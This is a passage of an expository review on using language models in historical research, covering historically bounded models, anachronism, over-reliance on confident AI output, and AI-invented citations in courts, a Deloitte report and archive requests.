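Gemini's individual errors vary by about 1.8 points around their average. Averaging 1,000 quotations from each period reduces the effect of this variation to about 0.06 points, but it doesn't reduce the drift. Between 1550 and 1950, the drift would add about 1.4 points of warming that the experts didn't find in the same documents.

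Giving Gemini three similar examples with the correct ratings raised the correlation to 0.41 and reduced the average error to 1.4 points. Creanga and Dinu didn't test whether the examples also reduced the drift. Ratings from GHisBERT, a smaller model trained from scratch on historical German, had almost no correlation with the experts' (−0.02), so training on old text didn't guarantee accuracy.

### Errors that vary with period, language and region

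Johansen and colleagues argue that the same problem affects economic history more generally. Models learn mostly from recent text and have less text to learn from in languages other than English. Their errors therefore tend to vary with a document's period, language, region, social setting and complexity, which are often what historians want to compare.

Suppose that 20% of letters express fear in both 1650 and 1900. If a model detects half of the fearful letters from 1650 and 90% of those from 1900, its results will show a rise in fear from 10% to 18% of letters. To show how age can affect accuracy, Johansen and colleagues had a model rewrite 200 modern texts in older styles of English. A program that classifies emotions became less accurate as the style became more archaic.

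Overall accuracy can hide such errors. When GPT-5.5 labelled 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century books, it agreed with the historians on 94% of decisions about six basic emotions. But a program can have high accuracy even if it misses most cases of a rare emotion. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.69 for the six emotions and 0.60 for irony.

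An error that falls mostly on one group can also distort a comparison between groups. Johansen and colleagues used a simple classifier, not a language model, to guess the sex of Stockholm taxpayers in 1920 from their first names. It was right 81% of the time, but it mistook about a third of the women for men. The typical woman in the data earned about 56% less than the typical man, but the gap was 51% when calculated from the classifier's labels. The researchers brought the estimate back to about 56% by checking a random tenth of the taxpayers against the records.

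### Where models help historians

Hutchinson (2026), who studies how to test language models on historical work, recommends using them for tasks that suit their strengths and leaving interpretation to people. Johansen and colleagues make a similar distinction. Copying figures from a table can be difficult for software, but a person can easily check the result against the page. Judging a writer's political views requires knowledge of the period and its debates, and two careful readers may disagree.

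Transcription is a good use of models because researchers can check the output against the original. Johansen and colleagues report that models that process images often read historical documents more accurately than standard character-recognition software. Early evidence from German patents from 1877 to 1918 suggests that such a model can make fewer errors than human research assistants. These models sometimes invent numbers, so Johansen and colleagues recommend running character recognition first, then giving the model both the image and the recognised text and telling it to use only words and numbers found in that text.

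Models can also find documents on a theme that share no keywords with the researcher's query. Missed documents are a bigger problem than irrelevant results, because a researcher can rule out an irrelevant result by opening it but may never learn that a missed document exists. A failed search therefore isn't good evidence that an archive contains nothing on a subject.

Language models can translate documents that a researcher couldn't otherwise read, but the researcher can't check the translation. Someone who knows the language should check any passage on which an argument depends. Good results in one language don't reliably predict good results in another. When Creanga and Dinu had Gemini identify weather events in medieval records, it did worse on Latin than on German dialects, even though Latin was more standardised.

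## Language models as voices of past populations

A historian who uses a model to transcribe a letter can still check the letter itself. Some researchers want to put new questions to simulated people of the past, much as companies do with simulated voters. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed training models on the writings of past societies and then giving them modern surveys and experiments. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes their suggestion that such "faux individuals" could show how readily Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games. Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD* takes up the idea, advertising a doctoral project on populations of "virtual ancestors".

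### The case for questioning the dead

Researchers can't survey dead people. Michael Varnum, a psychologist at Arizona State University, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* that anyone who studies how attitudes have changed must rely on indirect evidence, such as divorce records, crime figures and the language of books.

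Varnum's argument starts from successes in simulating living people, such as GPT-4's ranking of treatments in the 70 American experiments. Models also resemble Western, English-speaking populations more than others, which he takes as a sign that a model picks up the outlook of the people who wrote its training text. A model trained on Roman or medieval Persian writing should then pick up some of those writers' outlook. If so, psychologists could test claims about human nature that they can now check only on living people. For example, surveys all over the world find that men and women differ in how many sexual partners they want, but there are no such surveys of societies from a thousand years ago.

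The argument has some force, because text preserves attitudes. A man who wrote in 1880 that wives should not earn wages left direct evidence of his view, and a model can draw on far more of this writing than a historian could read in a lifetime. Models might also allow experiments that can't be run on the past itself. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) gives the example of the "New Woman" novels, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. A researcher could train one model with these novels and another without them, then compare what the two write about marriage. However, this would measure the novels' effect on a model, not on the people who read them.

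### Anachronism

Anachronism is knowledge, language or values placed in a period where they do not belong. A modern model that answers as a Victorian has also learned from more than a century of later writing. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues that such a model has to suppress what it learned about the twentieth century, which a model trained only on nineteenth-century text does not need to do.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens compared three ways of getting a model to write like a book from 1905–1914. The cheapest was prompting GPT-4o with the date and one or more passages from the period. The second was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on period examples. The third was training from scratch, for which they used GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914.

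The researchers used both automated and human judges. The automated judge was a program trained to guess when a passage was written. They compared its guesses for each model's passages with its guesses for real ones, using a measure on which 0 means the two sets of dates have the same distribution. For the human tests, they chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as the disease beri-beri, which writers then often blamed on a fungus. Experts first judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. Other experts then saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the real one.

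| Source of the text | Mismatch in dates | Rated plausible | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.31–0.35 | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | Not tested | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 | 80% | 30% |
| GPT-1914, trained on period text | 0.006 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Real books, 1905–1914 | 0 | Not tested | 56% |

Text produced by prompting failed the automated test badly, and including twenty examples in the prompt worked no better than including one. When asked to continue a passage about photography, GPT-4o wrote about candid pictures and wildlife. Text from fine-tuned models passed the automated test but did not fool the experts, who would have picked each of the four answers about 25% of the time if they had been unable to tell them apart.

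Even people who had studied the period found it hard to rate single answers. They agreed 79% of the time, but this is only moderate agreement because two-thirds of the verdicts were "plausible". They often had to look things up, and they had to judge questions such as how ethnocentric an answer had to be to suit 1914. Someone without their training who chats with a simulated Victorian has little chance of noticing what is wrong.

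The human tests did not include GPT-1914, so the case for training from scratch rests mostly on the fact that a model can't repeat text it was never trained on. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* that restricting the original training text is the only real guarantee against anachronism. But this restriction made GPT-1914 less coherent. It continued the photography passage with collodion and gelatine plates, which suit the period, but also advised that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

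Newer models have made part of this result out of date. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a point of view. One is how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, to be answered as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu's real answer was that Indians themselves had taken the lead in it.

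With prompting alone, GPT-6 Astra's answers sounded only four years too modern on average. The hardest tasks asked for a new passage or a line of dialogue to fit a given setting. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 on these tasks, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and GPT-4o 26, on a scale where real period answers average 90. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, scored 33. Underwood and colleagues found that each 10-point lead adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that a human reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. A reader would therefore prefer GPT-6 Astra's answer to Talkie's about 69% of the time.

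The remaining fault of the modern models is that they caricature the past, exaggerating whatever separates it from the present. Characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women become exaggeratedly pious. Personas exaggerate the differences between living groups in a similar way. This would be a serious problem in a simulated survey, because a researcher measuring how much attitudes to women have changed would get an inflated answer.

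Talkie did better on a different test, in which the researchers compared the probability each model gave the real answer with the probabilities it gave several false ones. Talkie beat every modern model they tested this way, though it still chose the real answer only about a quarter of the time on the passage-writing tasks. This test matters more for estimating how common a view was, because a model that can write one convincing Victorian reply may still give a poor estimate of how many Victorians would have agreed with it.

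### How to build a model that stops at a date

A historically bounded model is one trained only on text written before a chosen date. The table compares three of them. The last two rows come from *A Language Model from 1913*, in which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM and asked all three models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. A model got credit if it added something correct to the description in the question.

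| | Talkie | TypewriterLM | GPT-1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (parameters) | 13 billion | 7.2 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Cutoff | End of 1930 | 1913 | 1900 |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases | 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% from Harvard Library's books | English text from before 1900 |
| Examples of conversation | Old manuals and reference books, then feedback from Claude | Replies worded from pre-1913 sources | Replies written by a modern model |
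| Events before the cutoff explained | 53% | 20% | 14% |
| Events after the cutoff explained | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

A model's cutoff date depends partly on copyright law. Talkie's training text stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on works up to that date, according to *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). TypewriterLM's stops just before the First World War.

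Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. A library may record the wrong date for a modern book, or an old book may have a new introduction. The Talkie team therefore trained a filter to recognise documents containing phrases from later periods, but Talkie still picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices from their text, but TypewriterLM could still date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918. They traced the likely source to the series *Mineral resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. The library's records gave that date to every volume. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

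The low figures in the last row are weaker evidence against leakage than they appear, because the models also recalled few events from before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM could explain only a fifth of the earlier events, so its training data may well have covered more of the later ones than the seven or so it could explain. Luo and colleagues also warn that modern social values could have leaked in undetected. Values are much harder to check than dates, and they are what a simulated survey is supposed to measure.

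Bounded models also need post-training, but the modern conversations usually used for it would introduce present-day influences. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on question-and-answer pairs made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. That wasn't enough, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies and then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour partly anachronistic, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after the process.

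Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule. Each reply in their examples could use only words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", and a program rejected any reply that broke this rule. They took some longer exchanges from catechisms, Dickens and parliamentary debates of 1853–1864. Even so, Claude wrote many of the questions, and a modern model filtered the pairs for quality. GPT-1900 had the least protection from modern influence at this stage, because it learned to converse from replies that a modern model had written without restrictions.

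Some modern influence may be unavoidable. As Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens point out, no authentic conversation exists between a twenty-first-century questioner and a respondent from 1914, so someone today has to decide what such a conversation would be like.

### Who speaks when the model answers

A model's training cutoff sets only the latest date its text can reflect. The historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as the American president. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen (2026) also asked 70 copies for their age, profession and home. Most replies described a man, a surprising number gave London as home, and the occupations included physician, journalist and gentleman.

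The answers of a model trained on historical text reflect the people who wrote, found a publisher and had their books kept. Removing all later text from the training data would not correct this bias. It might make the bias easier to miss, because a model that uses no modern phrases sounds like a real person from the period. TypewriterLM's training text includes records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which come closer than most sources to the speech of poor people, but these records make up only 0.07% of the text.

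Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, argues that historical language models reproduce the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. He distinguishes between claims about texts, about how a society wrote and talked about a subject, and about what its population thought. Evidence that is good enough to support a claim about texts may be useless for a claim about what the population thought.

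Varnum accepts that surviving texts overrepresent the educated elite. One of his remedies is to weight or adjust the models' answers using what psychologists know about the effects of social class today. But this assumes that class shaped attitudes in ancient Rome or Victorian England roughly as it does now, which is an anachronism. It also assumes the kind of stability in human psychology that the simulations were supposed to test.

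### What did farm labourers think of the Boer War?

Suppose someone asks TypewriterLM what English farm labourers thought of the Boer War of 1899–1902, and the answer is that they were staunchly patriotic. Suppose also that no later text leaked into its training data, so hindsight about later wars can't have affected the answer.

The reply probably draws on officers' memoirs, speeches in Parliament, and books by journalists and clergymen. Few farm labourers published anything, and those who did were unusual. Joseph Arch, for example, published an autobiography in 1898, but by then he had founded a national farm workers' union and sat in Parliament. For most labourers, the model has to rely on what other people wrote about them. Labourers may have told these writers only what they thought it wise to tell a landlord or a vicar.

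The answer could still be right, but it gives little reason to think so. Suppose published writers would have called labourers patriotic 90% of the time if most labourers supported the war, and 70% of the time if most didn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that most labourers supported the war should then raise it only to 56% after reading an answer that repeats the writers' usual description.

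Telling the model to answer as a labourer makes the problem worse, because the reply would be more convincing than the plain statement but no better as evidence. It may come in rustic dialect and mention a cottage and a sick child, but the model could have taken all of these from novels by people who had never worked on a farm.

In Poibeau's terms, the answer is some evidence of how published authors described farm labourers in wartime, but very little evidence about the labourers themselves. A historian could follow up on the descriptions by finding the books and checking who wrote them.

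Breen suggests building simulated people from documents that cover the poor, such as parish registers, court testimony and inventories of dead people's belongings. He imagines a thousand ordinary French people debating whether to overthrow the monarchy, but says the result would be structured speculation and wouldn't show what happened in 1789. A parish register can supply a labourer's age, marriage and number of children, but it rarely records what he thought of a war, so the model would still have to invent his opinion.

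### The Time Machine experiment

People who talk to a bounded model may change their minds about the past whether or not its answers are representative. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time Machine Experiments* with 240 people in the United States and Britain. They focused on the "illusion of moral decline", the common belief that people used to be more moral than they are now.

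The researchers randomly assigned each participant to Talkie or to GPT-5.5. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today and people about 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then talked to their model and predicted how it would complete sentences about contested moral questions. One sentence began with a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. Participants got feedback on their guesses, talked to the model again and repeated the ratings.

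| | Talkie | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago, before | 5.49 | 5.54 |
| Rating of people 100 years ago, after | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| Thought people valued morality less today, before | 61% | 54% |
| Thought people valued morality less today, after | 41% | 50% |

Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. Talking to Talkie narrowed the perceived gap between past and present by 0.79 points more than talking to GPT-5.5 did (95% interval 0.44 to 1.15). Participants' comments suggest they came to see morality as dependent on the era, but few said their own values had changed.

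Yakura and colleagues state that such an experiment "does not establish what people in the corresponding historical population believed". The choice of questions is one reason for caution. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve sentences in the pool, which covered subjects such as interracial marriage, abortion and women in high office. In the open conversations, participants tended to ask Talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality. Participants therefore encountered past views on the subjects where they differ most from present ones, and then lowered their ratings of how kind and honest people of the past were in general.

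Talkie's lack of later knowledge may not have caused the whole effect either. Participants knew they were talking to a historical model, and the two models also differed in size, style and ability. Levine and colleagues built a version of Talkie trained on modern web text, with the same design, which would make a fairer comparison. Participants gave their second ratings only minutes after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

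The experiment is good evidence that talking to a bounded model can change how people see the past, at least briefly. But an inaccurate model might have changed their views just as much. Participants couldn't compare Talkie's answers with what people thought in 1930, and the researchers could do so only roughly.

### Checking an answer when no survey exists

Scientific polling began in the 1930s, and Gallup's published questions start in 1935, five years after Talkie's cutoff. Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts on eight of their questions with the oldest Gallup results they could find, and the two agreed on five. Coin tosses would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls date from as late as 1969, and opinion may have changed by then, so the disagreements don't show that Talkie was wrong about 1930. The researchers treat the comparison as evidence about the model's "voice",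 not as a test of whether it matches the opinion of its own era.

A better test would use a model whose cutoff falls after polling began. The Ranke-4B family, which Luo and colleagues mention, has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could remove all reports of polls from the training text of the latest version, then compare its answers with polls from 1936 to 1946. Early polls have faults too, because interviewers could choose whom to approach as long as they filled quotas. If a model failed this test, nobody should trust the same method for 1850. If it passed, the case for 1850 would be only somewhat stronger, because fewer people could read and write then and less of their writing has survived.

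For earlier periods, votes are the closest substitute for a survey. Some farm labourers could vote by secret ballot in the British election of 1900, during the Boer War. But each constituency's result combines their votes with everyone else's, and they were choosing a member of Parliament rather than voting on the war itself. A referendum is easier to interpret, such as the one in October 1916 in which Australian men and women rejected military conscription by 51.6% to 48.4%. The vote came after TypewriterLM's cutoff, so researchers could give the model newspaper reports from 1916 and ask it to predict the result. A guess of 50% would come close to the national figure, so they should score the model on the differences between states, three of which voted in favour.

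Petitions include many people who had no vote, and they often show where the signatories lived. But they record only agreement, and the number of names depends on how hard the organisers worked. In 1848 the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men, claimed more than 5 million signatures on a petition. Parliamentary clerks counted fewer than 2 million, some of them obviously false, including Queen Victoria's. The total is therefore a poor measure of support. Researchers would do better to test whether a model can predict which towns produced more signatures than others of the same size.

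Researchers can test a model against diaries and letters kept out of its training text. Yakura and colleagues suggest training a model on one person's writings up to a given date and checking it against what that person wrote later. The same method could work for a community. Unpublished diaries that nobody has scanned would be best, because they can't be in any model's training text. Memorisation may be less of a problem than expected with obscure books, though. When Underwood and colleagues removed unpredictable names from passages in 16 little-known books for *Chronologic*, four modern models failed to restore any of them in 240 attempts.

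Testing a model on a diary excluded from its training data shows only how well it predicts the opinions of people who kept diaries. Researchers could learn more by comparing its accuracy for writers of different classes. If it predicted the opinions of clergymen much better than those of servants and labourers, the difference would give some idea of how far to trust it on people who left no writing. But so few labourers' diaries survive that a historian may learn more about labourers by reading them than by using them to test a model.

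## Why people trust confident text, and what followed when they did

Researchers can test a model against polls, votes or diaries, but most people who read a generated answer have only the text to judge it by. Participants in the Time Machine experiment, for example, changed their view of the past within minutes of talking to Talkie, although they had no way to tell whether its replies were typical of 1930.

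### Over-reliance and warranted trust

It is reasonable to trust a model a great deal if it is usually right. A reader who is 95% sure of answers that are right 95% of the time has the right amount of trust. A reader who is only 60% sure still trusts the model too much if its answers are right 30% of the time.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the usual definition of over-reliance: accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. This definition works well in an experiment, where the researcher knows the right answers. But it also covers someone who is misled once by a source that is right 99 times in 100, even though trusting that source was reasonable. Over many answers, luck averages out, and over-reliance shows up as a mismatch between the reader's confidence and the model's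 accuracy.

Researchers often measure this mismatch by sorting answers into groups according to the reader's confidence. If group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $c_m$ and a share $a_m$ of right answers, the calibration error is

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\left|c_m - a_m\right|$$

Suppose a reader is 90% sure of half the answers and 60% sure of the other half, but only 60% of the first half and 50% of the second are right. The reader's calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 30 and 10 points, which is 20 points. The measure ignores direction, so a reader who trusts a good model too little also has a high error.

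### What makes generated text convincing

Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several reasons why people believe generated text, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

One reason people trust confident text is that they take ease of reading as a sign of truth. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for human writers, who tend to write more clearly about subjects they understand. It fails with language models, which write just as smoothly when they are wrong. In the Polish exam study, essays that defended a false thesis earned almost exactly the same marks as essays that rejected it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) suggests that people examine fluent, confident output less because they treat it as authoritative. Its experiments did not test this, since they varied whether the answers were right, not how easy they were to read.

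The evidence on confident wording is much stronger. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50–63% of the time. In one experiment, 179 people saw answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, participants' confidence in the answers rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure".

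Readers have good reason to respond to such phrases, which would be useful if models said "I am sure" only when they were likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues found some information about whether an answer was right in the probability the model assigned to it, which users normally can't see. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities reached 75–78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 59–60%. In UC Irvine's announcement (2025), Steyvers calls this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

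Length and detail also increased people's confidence. The same experiment included long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and answers with no explanation. People trusted the long explanations most, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the same measure with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance. A long explanation should help an expert check it for mistakes. These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do that, and so do most people who ask a model about something they don't know.

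Citations may convince readers because they make a claim look checkable. A case name with a volume and page number, or an archive's catalogue number, looks like the result of research, and a reader may assume that nobody would invent something so easy to expose. The evidence for this comes mostly from the court and archive cases below, not from experiments. Connecting a model to real documents reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still produced false or unsupported material 17–33% of the time.

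Checking also costs time, and it can be reasonable not to bother. If an answer is wrong with probability $p$, the mistake would cost $L$ and a check would cost $c$, checking is worthwhile when

$$pL > c$$

assuming that the check would catch the mistake. A lawyer who thinks that a citation has a 2% chance of being false, and that a false one would cost $5,000, should be willing to spend up to $100 worth of time on it. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, so the lawyer should check it. Someone settling a bet about a film probably shouldn't. The calculation goes wrong if the reader underestimates $p$, which confident wording encourages, or if somebody else has to pay for the mistake.

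### Experiments with wrong answers

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In their first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles. About a third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did,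 they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. They were also more confident (77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone).

The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same mistake without its advice. People who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. That fall is still large, especially since it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

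Access to the chatbot still raised overall scores. If it was right half the time, as the researchers intended, people with access averaged about 51%, or 5 points more than people without it. But they had little idea which of their answers were wrong because of the chatbot.

In another of their experiments, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Such feedback is rare outside a laboratory, and someone who asks a model what farm labourers thought in 1900 will never get any.

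Access to a model can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. The table shows how often participants declined.

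| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

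The second experiment also recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI and with no money at stake, people's confidence averaged about 30 and they got 28% of the questions right. They were aware that they knew little about the subject. With AI, their average confidence rose to 76, but they got 10% right. This is a clear case of over-reliance in the sense of a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and the mismatch is much larger than in the puzzle experiment.

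When participants stood to gain or lose 10 cents on each answer, they asked for advice slightly less often and got more questions right. In the second experiment, accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%, still only about half the 33% that people achieved without AI with the same money at stake. Larger sums might have had a larger effect.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following advice is usually rational, which is why they chose questions the model would get wrong. Their results therefore show how people react to bad advice but don't measure how often people get it. Some leading models answered many of the same questions correctly, though every model tested failed the hardest one, about a vehicle in an Italian comedy. A participant who knew only that chatbots are usually good at trivia had some reason to believe this one. The participants' mistake was to stay so confident when the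 details were obscure enough that they might have wondered how a model trained mostly on text could know them.

Trust in confident text matters for generated claims about public opinion and the past, because the right answer is often that nobody knows. A reader who would otherwise have accepted that there is no evidence of what farm labourers thought may form a definite view after reading such a claim.

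### People who trust too little

Plenty of people ignore AI advice, and some of them lose by it. In the second of Shaw and Nave's experiments, everyone had access to the chatbot, but 170 of the 485 participants used it once or never. Without a time limit, these people got 51.5% of the puzzles right. Those who used it more often got 80.0% right when it was set to be right and 20.4% when it was set to be wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability $a$, the regular users can expect to score

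$$80.0a + 20.4(1-a)$$

per cent, which equals 51.5% when $a$ is about 0.52. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so the people who avoided it lost nothing. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the regular users would score about 74%, and avoiding it would be a costly mistake. The comparison is rough because participants chose for themselves how much to use the chatbot, and regular users might have behaved differently with a better one.

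Participants sometimes consulted the chatbot and then rejected good advice. Those without a time limit followed right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 75% of the time. They were sceptical of about a fifth of the advice, but their scepticism hardly depended on whether the advice was right.

Steyvers and colleagues found a little more skill at telling when to doubt the model. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, the model had been right in only 39% of cases, compared with about half overall, but their own answers were right in only 33%. When the model's wording matched its level of certainty, people got better at judging whether it was right, but their own answers didn't become more accurate. Recognising a doubtful answer helps only people who know a better one, can look it up or are willing to leave the question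 open.

Shaw and Nave also cite older research in which people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and other research in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Trust therefore depends partly on whether people see an algorithm's errors. In the puzzle experiment without feedback, people who had received more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

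### Invented court cases

Lawyers provide the best-documented examples of misplaced trust, because courts publish their decisions and citations to nonexistent cases are fairly easy to expose. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the most famous example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and penalised them.

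Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus some in which the use of AI was only alleged. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer.

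Four decisions from April and May 2026 show the range of consequences:

| Court | Who used the material | What was false | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court, North Carolina | Person without a lawyer | 9 invented cases | Warning |
| Supreme Court of Alabama | Lawyer | 5 invented cases, 3 false quotations | $17,200, a ban on some filings and referral to the bar |
| Supreme Court of Georgia | Prosecutor and trial judge | 2 invented cases, 2 misrepresented ones | Trial court's order cancelled, 6-month suspension from appearing before the court |
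| Superior Court of Quebec | Arbitrator | 4 invented cases, 1 invented scholarly work | Arbitrator's award annulled |

False citations in judges' orders and arbitrators' awards are more serious than the size of the penalties suggests, because they have already helped to decide somebody's case. When a false citation appears in a lawyer's brief, the opponent or the judge can still catch it before the ruling. In India, a lawyer challenging a tribunal's order alleged that nobody could verify most of the judgments the order cited. The Supreme Court treated this as a question of integrity and asked for a list of the disputed citations. The database lists the use of AI in that case as alleged.

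Courts often infer AI use from the false citations, and many entries in Charlotin's database list the tool as "implied". Some entries name products from legal publishers. In one New York case, the database lists LexisNexis as the tool behind seven invented cases, for which the lawyer had to pay $2,500. Filing a citation without looking it up is unsafe even with such a product, though a lawyer might reasonably trust it more than a general chatbot.

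As with historical sources, invented cases are easier to catch than real ones that a brief misrepresents. Hicks also warns of arguments that subtly harm the client.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that don't exist and contained a false reference to a court case, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

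Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and identified them as AI hallucinations. A journalist then put a welfare academic's concerns to the department. In an email released by DEWR, a deputy secretary forwarded the enquiry to Deloitte, called the allegations serious and asked for an answer by the end of the day. On 3 October, the department posted a new version with more than a dozen of the earlier errors removed, according to Region, a Canberra news site.

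The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o through a system the department licensed and hosted. Accounting Times reported that Deloitte had not confirmed whether this caused the mistakes. In an apology on 14 October that did not mention AI, Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm agreed to a repayment.

The department maintained that the substance of the review and all its recommendations still stood. This may be true, since much of the review was about how the system itself worked, which doesn't depend on the footnotes. But readers had reason to think that experts had read the works cited. Once some of those works turned out not to exist, readers couldn't know how carefully Deloitte had checked the rest without repeating some of Deloitte's work. The department had commissioned an independent review partly to avoid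 doing that work itself.

### Requests for records that never existed

Historians and family researchers sometimes ask a chatbot where to find a document, then ask an archive for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives are among the most used in the world, warned about this in December 2025 (Library Learning Space, 2026). According to the ICRC's *Important notice*, chatbots invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even "references to platforms that have never existed". Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, cites the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository as examples.

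The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, though only some of these include invented sources. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, told Vergano that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A published book that appears in no library's catalogue is probably invented. But the only copy of a letter may be in a box that nobody has catalogued in detail, so its absence from the catalogue proves little.

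Someone who trusts a chatbot can generate a false reference and send it to an archive in a few seconds, and an archivist may then spend hours looking for the source. The Library of Virginia planned to ask researchers to check their sources first and disclose any that came from AI, and to limit the time its staff spend on verification. As a result, people with genuine but incomplete references may get less help than they used to.

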